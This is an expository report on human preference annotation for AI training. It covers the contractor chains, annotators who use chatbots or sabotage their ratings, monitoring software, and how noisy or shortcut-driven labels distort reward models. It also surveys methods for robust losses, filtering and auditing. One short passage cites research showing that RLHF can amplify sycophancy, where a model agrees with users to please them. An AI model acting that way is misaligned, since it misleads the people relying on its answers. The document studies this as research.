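AI developers buy much of their annotation from data companies, which recruit annotators directly or through further contractors. One of these companies, Scale AI, owns the platform Outlier and has had OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as customers, according to Nieman Lab. By June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and relying more on newer suppliers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). One of them was Mercor, a former recruitment business that now finds professionals to produce training data.

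Google's chain of contractors is longer. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employs some of the people who rate Google's AI and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to the 2025 study *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The study is by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google also buys ratings from Accenture and used to buy them from Appen, according to a Guardian article based on accounts from ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reposted the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

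A long chain of contractors makes it easy to pass on responsibility. More than 200 people who rated Google's AI lost their jobs in 2025, and many of them said it was because they had complained about pay. Google replied that GlobalLogic, which employed them, was responsible for their working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*.

Annotators know little about who is buying their work or how many others are doing it. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine. Managers at Mercor referred to the buyer only as "the client", and annotators who worked out who it was could not tell even their colleagues. They could usually only guess how many other people were on a project. When one illustrator joined a project's group chat, she learned that she was one of about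 5,000 people.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The finished labels and the results of its own checks | What annotators did before answering |
| Data company | Submissions, tracked time and sometimes screenshots | Whether an annotator read what was on the screen |
| Reviewer | Submissions and patterns across them | How the annotator produced them |
| Annotator | The prompt, the responses and the instructions | The buyer, the purpose and often the reason for a rejection |

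*A typical arrangement; access varies between projects.*

A data company may not know who is working for it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. If someone buys or rents an account, the worker number on each label identifies the person who registered the account instead of the person who did the labeling.

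### Annotators who use chatbots

Data companies sell human judgement, so they forbid annotators to use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, that some annotators on OpenAI projects use it anyway. The article draws on internal documents and the accounts of three annotators, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands. One annotator admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work.

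Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor has a commercial interest in seeming strict, and the annotators have an interest in explaining themselves, but both agree that removals happen, so that part of the account is fairly reliable.

Many annotation projects now ask for written work as well as a choice between responses. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project on which hundreds of annotators read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several responses. The written parts give reviewers something to check, but they also take longer, and a chatbot can produce them in seconds. An annotator who only has to choose between A and B can save more time by guessing than by using a chatbot.

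A July 2026 New Scientist investigation found that many people paid to train leading models use chatbots to do the work. One annotator, called Alice in the article, said that she felt no guilt and that only careless users get caught, because a chatbot will leave out the usual signs of AI writing if asked. Another, called Bob, used AI for his training work on Outlier and was then promoted to a role that included catching others who did so. He said that managers wavered between tolerating AI and banning it.

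Neither investigation provides a rate of AI use among annotators. Suppose a project has 10,000 annotators, roughly the size of the largest ones in the documents Cox saw, and its managers dismiss 100 people for using AI. Those 100 could be half of the 200 people using it, or one in 30 of 3,000. A rise in dismissals could likewise come from more cheating or from better detection.

Studies of online workers give a rough idea of the possible scale. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2023. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on software trained to recognise AI text and on records of typing and pasting. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues,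 put the figure at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed online research participants for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Participants may hide such use or have different ideas of what counts as help, but the figure is close to the estimates based on detection.

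These rates should not be applied directly to annotators. All three studies concern writing, and AI-text detectors don't work on a choice between A and B. Commercial annotators are also explicitly banned from using chatbots and can lose weeks of income, which should discourage them. But chatbots have become much better and more widely used since 2023, and some annotators face time pressure that the people in these studies did not.

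### Random choices and deliberate sabotage

A fourth annotator, who has worked on models for several AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. The annotator doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too, which is close to the reasoning that Kerr and Bruun's experiments on dispensability would predict.

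This is a rare first-hand account of loafing in paid annotation, but it comes from one anonymous person, whose remark about hundreds of others may be an excuse rather than the cause. Also, deliberately choosing the worst response is sabotage rather than loafing, since it takes some reading to identify it.

One saboteur makes very little difference to a large pool. In the landlord example, if one annotator in 300 picks the response they think worse, the firm message's 70% share of the labels falls by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. But if one in five does so, the share falls to 62%, the same as if 40% of all choices were coin flips.

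### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed leak about poor work came from Scale AI. In 2025 Sam Blum reported in the business magazine Inc. on internal documents about the company's training work for Google's Gemini models. One programme, Bulba Experts, was meant to employ specialists. According to Futurism's account of the documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what Scale called spam. This included gibberish, incorrect information and explanations written by a chatbot, and many of the people who submitted it were still paid.

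Scale disputed the article and told Inc. that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before any data reached customers. This does not contradict the documents, which concern the work contributors submitted rather than the work Scale delivered. To compare the two, an outsider would need to know how much Scale removed and how much bad work remained in the data Google received.

The word "spam" also covers several causes of bad labels. Someone who submits gibberish is shirking, or perhaps running a fraud from several accounts. Someone who writes an incorrect explanation may have tried hard in a subject they don't know, and Inc. described the contributors as unqualified. But paying for gibberish rewards shirking, no matter who submits it.

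### Trackers and reviewers

Data companies use software to watch annotators at work. Dzieza reports that Mercor tracked time to the second with Insightful, a program that monitored everything annotators did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and the program prompted annotators to confirm they were working if they typed nothing for a few minutes. According to Bob, Outlier used Hubstaff, which took screenshots at random intervals, and he searched the screenshots for signs of chatbot use.

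Such tools can catch someone who is watching television or pasting from ChatGPT on the same computer, but they can miss an annotator who consults a chatbot on a phone. They are much worse at measuring careful reading, because a person studying two long responses may type nothing for several minutes and so look idle. Even a perfect record of the screen would miss some inattention, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

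Tracking can also make the data company's own records less accurate. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues disappear from Mercor's group chat the day after they admitted exceeding a target time. He began turning Insightful off while he read the instructions, and he kept working unpaid when he ran over the target. A manager looking at the recorded times would have concluded that the target was realistic.

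On the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, some annotators review other annotators' work, adding human judgement to the software. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar, or AI-detection software, which the internal guidance treats as unreliable. To spot AI use, they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use.

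Keeping the rules secret makes them harder to evade, but it also makes mistakes in enforcement harder to correct. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were suspended without pay for three months for breaking unspecified guidelines, until a manager who knew the worker stepped in. Workers who naturally write with many dashes, or who work quickly because they know the subject, may be unable to defend themselves if they don't know what they are accused of.

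Reviewers have the same reasons to save effort as the annotators they review. A reviewer on an hourly wage, unlike the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory, gains nothing by checking more carefully. Bob had also broken the rule himself before he began enforcing it. A second layer of reviewers can check the first, but their work needs checking too.

### When careful work pays less

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents included annotators, search raters and content moderators, and worked for 28 vendors. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The two organisations recruited people through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to take part. AWU-CWA is also a union that represents workers in this industry and campaigns for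 better conditions. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate for the whole industry, but the practices workers describe show how a job can discourage careful work.

Time limits are the clearest example. Of the respondents, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At a typical wage of $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute item effectively earns $7 an hour.

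An hourly wage that covers only the target time for each item is really a payment per item, so it penalises slow reading. In theory, an ordinary hourly wage does not. A target can still be useful if it allows enough time for careful work, because it limits how long a buyer pays someone to do nothing.

Some Outlier projects had a harsher rule, under which a task expired at the time limit and the annotator received nothing. If a one-hour task takes 70 minutes to do carefully, annotators get paid only if they cut corners. Annotators on another project had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it did not, which gave them a reason to submit a doubtful failure when time was running out.

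A shared queue adds to the rush. One annotator told Dzieza that everyone on her Mercor project dropped what they were doing when new tasks appeared and worked as fast as they could while a bar showed how many remained. When annotators are paid per task, anyone who reads slowly leaves more tasks to others. Two-thirds of respondents in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

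The standards are often vague. Only 14% of respondents said that their employer had made the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the AI responses the worker handled each day. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down a former Outlier worker whose field was business. Managers discouraged appeals and recommended completing more tasks to raise the average score. Annotators have less reason to take extra care if it has no predictable effect on their scores.

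About 83% of the survey's respondents were assigned tasks without adequate training at least once a month, judging by the detailed answers, although the summary gives 87%. A quarter were not paid for training, and just over half were not paid for taking qualification tests. Annotators who have to study new instructions in their own time have a reason to skim them. One fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. If that is right, stricter monitoring of effort would not fix most of the problem.

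Job insecurity can make annotators work harder or less hard. Longreads excerpted an account by a screenwriter named Fowler, who joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. An annotator who earns $600 a week and expects a project to last three months stands to lose about $7,800 if caught cheating. If the project could end next week anyway, the expected loss may be only $600. But an annotator with no other income may fear losing even that and work harder.

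Pay can also fall without any change in the work. In November 2025 Mercor ended the tagging project for Meta that employed the illustrator and about 5,000 other people at $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same work on a renamed project for $16 an hour. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits got shorter and pay fell. Someone who was careful at the start may reasonably decide to take less care under the new terms.

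### Workers or job design

Alice's account suggests that some annotators would use a chatbot whenever they could get away with it. No job design is likely to make everyone careful, and a data company has to remove people who submit gibberish or let software do their work, if only to be fair to those who read everything.

Other cases suggest that working conditions can lead to shirking. A retail expert at Mercor was writing requests that an AI model would fail to answer, which takes time and ingenuity. Mercor cut her target from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Her account suggests that the shorter target led her to cheat, although people tend to emphasize pressure when they explain why they broke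 a rule.

Chris, who was under much the same pressure at the same company, also switched off Insightful, but he used the time to read instructions without pay. Insightful would have recorded nothing for either worker. A longer time target would have spared Chris the unpaid work and removed the retail expert's main reason for using a chatbot. It would also have cost Mercor or its client more per task, and they could not easily have measured what the extra money bought.

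## What careless labels do to reward models and trained models

Careful annotation takes longer and costs more, so developers need to know how much harm careless labels do. Random choices mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns, but a shortcut that many annotators share can reverse them.

### When careless choices are random

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would choose response A over response B, and η, the share of items annotators judge carefully, is 0.7. In the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, A then gets 78% of the labels, and the best-fitting reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27. The reward model still scores A above B, as it would at any η above zero.

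Large gaps shrink by more than small ones:

| Careful annotators who choose A | Reward gap if every label is careful | Labels for A at η = 0.7 | Fitted reward gap at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

Even a response that every careful annotator rejected would win 15% of the labels, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.73. The reward model therefore penalises a disastrous response only a little more than a poor one.

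In the last stage of training, the developer rewards the language model for high scores but penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often and β is 1. After training, it would choose A over B 90% of the time if all the labels were careful, and 78% of the time if η were 0.7. The developer could restore the 90% by lowering β to about 0.58. But if 99% of careful annotators rejected a response, the model would still give it 5% of the time instead of 1%.

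Random choices also make each label less informative. When careful annotators are almost evenly divided, a change in the true gap moves the observed share of labels by only η times as much as it would if everyone were careful. The number of labels needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label has about η² times the information of a careful one. At η = 0.7 that is 49%, so the developer needs roughly twice as many labels. For the pair that careful annotators split 90 to 10, the developer needs nearly four times as many to measure the gap as precisely, even if the developer knows η.

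### When careless annotators take the same shortcut

Now suppose that careful annotators choose the longer of two responses 30% of the time, and that a share s of all labels comes from people who click on the longer response without reading. The longer response wins this share of the labels:

0.3(1 − s) + s = 0.3 + 0.7s

The majority reverses once s passes about 29%. At s = 40%, as in the landlord example, the longer response wins 58% of the labels. A majority vote of 11 labels is then wrong about 70% of the time, a vote of 101 about 95% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 almost always.

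If some annotators take the shortcut of always choosing the longer response, the majority preference reverses first in close comparisons. When 45% of careful annotators prefer the longer response, it gains a majority once shortcut labels make up about 9% of the total. When only 10% of careful annotators prefer it, that share has to reach about 44%. A reward model trained on such labels could still reject long responses that are obviously bad, and so pass a test made of clear cases, while favouring length when the difference in quality is modest.

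Further training can then magnify the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses a similar case in which annotators tend to favour responses that agree with the user. The learned reward favours agreement too, and optimising for that reward can make such responses more common than they were before training. A shared preference for longer responses could be amplified in the same way.

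Annotators may also share a bias even when they aren't trying to save effort. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many annotators' judgement in the same direction, and that this shift could carry over into the trained model. The paper presents this as plausible but does not demonstrate it.

Human labels can match a task's reward less often than random choices would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices on two datasets of robot-hand movements with the reward that defined success in the task. The choices contradicted that reward 60% of the time on one dataset and 55% on the other. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so careless random answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The labelers may have relied on a misleading cue or cared about something the reward leaves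 out.

### Experiments that corrupt the labels

Researchers measure the damage by taking labels they treat as correct, corrupting some of them, and training a model on the result. They usually reverse a random share ε of the labels. On average, half of all coin flips match the careful choice, so reversing a share ε has the same effect as replacing a share 2ε with coin flips. The equivalent commitment rate is therefore η = 1 − 2ε. Reversing 15% of labels corresponds to an η of 0.7, and reversing 30% to an η of 0.4.

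*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. A large reward model stood in for the careful annotator. The researchers corrupted its choices at rates from 5% to 50% and used them to train a smaller language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's output higher than the untrained model's.

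Up to a corruption rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45%, but at 50%, training made the model worse.

The η² rule helps explain why the losses accelerate. With 10% of its labels reversed, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons carries roughly as much information as 64,000 careful ones. The equivalent falls to 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40%, and 1,000 at 45%. By this arithmetic, a developer gains most from more careful work when annotators are already very careless.

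Wu reversed up to half of the labels in Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models of two sizes. In the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model, which had two billion parameters, lost half its gap at 33%, where the coin-flip arithmetic would leave at most 35% of the gap. It may have kept more of its gap than the arithmetic allows because it saw the data only once, too briefly for its gaps to reach their best-fitting size even with the original labels.

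A developer could easily miss this decline. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in a test pair fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends on which response scores higher, not by how much, and random errors mostly preserve that order. Wu found statistical tests that could detect the corruption, but they required training several models or a reward model known to be clean.

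Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose among responses. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answers. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores for their selections kept rising as the number of answers increased. This is bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, but it would look like progress to a developer who saw only those scores.

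Random errors may also lead a reward model to rely on shortcuts such as length. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of them, although the reversals did not favour longer responses. Perhaps length is one of the few patterns simple enough to learn from labels that carry little information about subtler qualities.

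*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them, which is closer to the coin-flip model. When half the labels were random, equivalent to an η of 0.5, average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. When all of them were random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance. Scores on safety questions held up well, while those on reasoning and difficult chat questions dropped more. If annotators' real lapses are similarly random, they will do the most damage to a model's judgement of subtle errors, where careful human reading is also hardest to replace.

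### Which errors do the most harm

In the experiments so far, every label was equally likely to be wrong, but real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and that training a language model on a flawed reward tends to amplify the flaws.

Gao and colleagues also tested errors that fell mainly on pairs of similar quality, and found that they did about as much harm as uniform errors at the same overall rate. But Wu found a large difference in a more extreme test, which reversed every label in either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The signal stayed largely intact when the large-gap pairs were reversed, but was nearly destroyed when the small-gap pairs were. In the second case, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of test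 pairs differently from its clean version, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong.

This may be because a reversed label on a clear-cut pair contradicts many other labels, whereas a model trained on consistently reversed close pairs learns a coherent but wrong rule about fine distinctions. Annotators who label close pairs at random would do less damage than consistent reversal, because about half of their labels would still be right. A shared shortcut is more like Wu's test, since it can skew the labels on most close pairs in the same wrong direction.

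Optimising a model too hard against its reward model can also make it worse. As training or selection pushes scores higher, the top responses increasingly score well because of the reward model's mistakes, and real quality stops rising and may fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. They used a large reward model to supply up to 300,000 labels, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses.

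The peak improvement in quality rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so halving a set of 300,000 comparisons lowers that square root by only about 3%. If random carelessness acts like a loss of labels, a developer with a very large pool can tolerate a lot of it.

The same pattern appeared when 33.6% of the labels differed from the large model's true ranking, although Aouad and colleagues suspect that more labels are then needed for the errors to average out. The researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the reversals would have fallen on pairs with nearly equal rewards. Such reversals resemble honest disagreement among careful people more than the labels of annotators who have stopped reading, so the 33.6% does not correspond to an η of about 0.33.

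### Why some systems tolerate bad labels

Results on tolerance for labelling errors vary a great deal, partly because the systems use their labels differently. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*) trained simulated two-legged walkers to stand, walk and run. They trained some on people's comparisons of pairs of movements and others on error-free labels computed from each task's official score. For the first 190,000 of 500,000 training steps, while people were still supplying labels, the two kinds of label produced nearly identical performance, even on tasks where the labels often differed.

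This tolerance is weak evidence about careless individuals, because 50 people judged each pair and the researchers used the most common answer. Suppose that a careful person is right 80% of the time and η is 0.6. A single label is then right 68% of the time, but a majority of 50 is right more than 99% of the time. The vote had removed nearly all such random error before training began, which is probably also why keeping only the pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the results. A developer who buys one label per item has no vote to remove these errors.

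The vote could not remove errors that people shared. After the last round of labelling, when the walker's movements were close to what the task required, training on human labels fell behind training on computed labels. The walker reached 61% of the best achievable score at standing with human labels, compared with 96% with computed ones. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%). The researchers concluded that people struggle to guide the walker once the behaviours they compare are nearly right. In one case, the "walk" it learned from human labels was a run.

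Other systems are much less tolerant of wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tested methods that learn to control a simulated body from a fixed set of comparisons. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets, while the paper's own method stayed stable.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on problems with checkable answers, where a bad label is a wrong answer key. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe threshold. When half the keys were wrong, none of the improved training algorithms came close to matching ordinary training on correct keys. Preference data may be more forgiving because many comparisons give information about the same general quality, such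 as clarity, so the correct ones can offset an error, while a wrong key may be the only information the model gets about that problem.

The injected errors in these experiments stand in for real low effort. Researchers corrupt each label independently, but careless labels probably cluster in particular annotators, late hours and long responses. When the original labels come from people, as in Wu's experiment, they already contain an unknown amount of carelessness. If the original annotators had an η of 0.8, reversing 15% of their labels would lower it to 0.56, rather than the 0.7 that would result from a starting η of 1.

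No published study appears to have measured how carefully people worked and then trained models on their labels. An experiment comparing annotators with and without review could do this by training one model on each group's labels. Any difference between the models would come from real lapses, including any shortcuts the unreviewed group took.

### Changing how the model learns from labels

Once a developer has the labels, the simplest precaution is to keep the model from fitting them too closely. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by increasing the penalty for drifting from the original model and by switching off a larger random share of the network during training. Neither method repaired the damage, and both sometimes made the results worse.

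Other repairs change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss when the label says that A is better, and L(B, A) the loss for the opposite label. Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong and mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(A, B) + εL(B, A)

This keeps the model from becoming too confident about any single label, but it does not undo the effect of the errors. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that does:

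robust loss = [(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Subtracting the second term cancels the effect of random reversals on average. Both formulas assume that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, and the developer must supply ε. The table applies them to the two examples from the start of the section. For the shortcut, the table assumes the developer knows that 40% of labels are careless, believes they are random, and so sets ε to 0.2.

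| Loss | 30% of labels are coin flips | 40% of labels go to the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 2.20 for the better response | 0.85 for the shorter response |
| Ordinary | 1.27 for the better response | 0.32 for the longer response |
| Smoothed | 0.83 for the better response | 0.19 for the longer response |
| Robust | 2.20 for the better response | 0.55 for the longer response |

When careless labelers flip coins, smoothing shrinks a gap that was already too small, while the robust loss restores it exactly. When they share a shortcut, smoothing reduces the model's confidence in the wrong answer, but the robust loss increases it. The robust loss is also sensitive to the value of ε. In the coin-flip example, a developer who guessed 20% instead of the true 15% would get a gap of 3.37 instead of 2.20.

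The correction does not restore the lost information either. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data. Since 1 − 2ε equals η, this is the same factor of 1/η² as before.

The researchers tested the losses on a model that continues film reviews in a positive tone. After they reversed 40% of 10,000 labels, ordinary DPO averaged a score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing lowered the score to 0.83, and the robust loss restored it to 0.99. With a separate reward model, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. The test suited the theory well because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone and had reversed the labels at random themselves.

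Some later losses give labels different amounts of influence. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) requires a reversed label's influence on training to fall to zero as the model's confidence that the label is wrong increases, and proves that Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method, does not meet this condition. Reducing the influence of labels that the model rates as unlikely makes sense if errors are isolated. But if the model has already learned a shortcut from careless labels, it will rate the careful labels as unlikely, and those will lose influence instead.

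### Filtering and weighting

A developer can also discard labels that seem unreliable. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their large reward model showed a clear preference. This improved the trained model when the errors fell mainly on close pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. It did not help when labels were reversed uniformly at random, as they are when careless raters choose by coin flip, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors as before. They also filtered with the same reward model that had defined the correct answers, which a developer does not have. A filter built on a reward model that had learned to favour length would keep the pairs with the greatest difference in length.

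*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides larger-scale evidence. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the curation over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. The comparison supports careful selection, but it does not separate the effect of careless labeling from the effects of other faults that uncurated data may have.

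Filtering out whole annotators can work where filtering pairs fails, because one person's random labels leave a pattern across many items. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) considered chatbot users who compare a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, so their choices can be used to estimate each user's attentiveness, η. Cai and Li simulated 400 users, about a fifth with an η of 0.2 and the rest with 0.98, and trained a language model on their labels with DPO. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the model's win rate against the untrained model from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another.

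When the simulated users' attentiveness varied smoothly instead of falling into two groups, filtering brought a gain of only one point on the second set of prompts. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no signal to use and brought no gain. Dropping too many users also hurt, because too little data remained. Users who took shortcuts could also pass as careful. If the stronger model usually writes longer answers, someone who always clicks on the longer one will look highly attentive.

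A developer can give annotators' labels different weights instead of dropping annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real labels from two datasets where several people judged each pair. They jointly estimated each annotator's reliability and the most likely correct answer, removed pairs that looked like ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

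On the dataset with 227 identifiable annotators, revising the labels, removing ties and applying the weights raised one DPO-trained model's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a stronger starting model, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Models trained with another method, SimPO, improved more on some tests. Much of the benefit seems to have come from revising the labels and removing ties, since the first model still reached 45.4% without the weights. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators had said they were least confident about gave 45.2%.

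The second dataset had no annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as if it were one person. Training improved in most comparisons on this dataset too, but a position's weight doesn't show that a particular annotator was careless. Even with true IDs, the method estimates how well an annotator's labels fit with everyone else's, which depends on skill and taste as well as effort.

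The estimate also assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given the correct answer. Annotators who all choose the longer response violate this assumption, so the method can treat their shared answer as correct and give careful annotators less weight.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each annotator's contribution to the loss by a consistency score, based partly on whether the person gives the same answer when an item is repeated later or shown with the responses in a different order. An annotator who answers at random would get a low weight, but one who always picks the longer response would pass both checks. To catch that annotator, a developer would need some pairs in which careful readers had already judged the longer response to be worse.

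## Auditing annotators when there is no right answer

A developer who wants to reward, retrain or drop an individual annotator first has to estimate that person's commitment rate, η. This is hard with preference labels because a careful annotator can disagree with everyone else. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating η without a correct answer for each item. An expert can judge some of the items the annotator has judged, or the annotator can judge some items twice.

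### Checking labels against an expert

Suppose that careful annotators choose response A with probability p and that the expert chooses it with probability pₑ. A careful annotator agrees with the expert when both choose A or both choose B, while a coin flip agrees with the expert half the time. Combining the two gives

P(annotator agrees with expert) = (1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

The number c measures how strongly, and how similarly, careful annotators and the expert feel about an item. If both choose A 90% of the time, c is 0.64, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of such items. If both choose the firm message to the landlord 70% of the time, c is only 0.16 and agreement falls to 58%. If careful annotators choose A 90% of the time but the expert does so only 30% of the time, c is −0.32, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 34% of the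 time, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

An audit depends on the average of c over the items checked. Suppose that this average is 0.2. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 agrees 58% of the time. If a and b are the two agreement rates, the number of items needed to tell these annotators apart, with a 5% chance of error each way, is about

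n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

An expert would have to judge about 6,500 items again to find out that a fifth of an annotator's labels were random. Liu and colleagues imagine an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, so the expert would have to recheck more than six weeks of that person's work.

Much of the noise comes from the expert, whose own choice on a divided item is partly arbitrary. The average c would be 0.2 if careful readers split about 72 to 28 on every item and the expert were simply one of them. If the auditor instead compared the annotator's labels with the response most careful readers preferred, c would rise to 0.45 and the audit would need about 1,100 items. But the auditor would have to pay several careful readers to judge each item to find out which response most of them prefer.

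Liu and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the error of any audit, even one that uses the exact value of p for every item. The two error probabilities add up to at least ½exp(−nD), where n is the number of items per annotator and D measures how much the distributions of the two annotators' labels differ. On three of the four preference datasets, bringing this limit down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 items per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear.

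These figures are optimistic because a real test generally does worse than the limit. For items that split 72 to 28, the formula allows a combined error of 10% after about 330 items, but the best test needs the 1,100 calculated above. The estimates also depend on how divided people are. The researchers took these probabilities from reward models for two datasets, human ratings for the third, and GPT-4's ratings for the fourth, rather than measuring them by collecting repeated votes.

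Even a few hundred expert judgements per annotator per week would be expensive. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check them. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging workers in layers below a single supervisor, so that the supervisor's workload stays bounded however many workers there are. This spreads the checking among more people but does not make any one comparison more informative. In preference annotation, each check would still compare one person's taste with another's.

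### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check avoids differences in taste by comparing annotators with themselves. The company slips some items into the queue a second time and counts how often the two answers match. Liu and colleagues assume that the answers match half the time on items the annotator labels at random. On items the annotator judges with care, they differ with probability δ/2, where δ measures how unstable a careful person's preferences are. Hence

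P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

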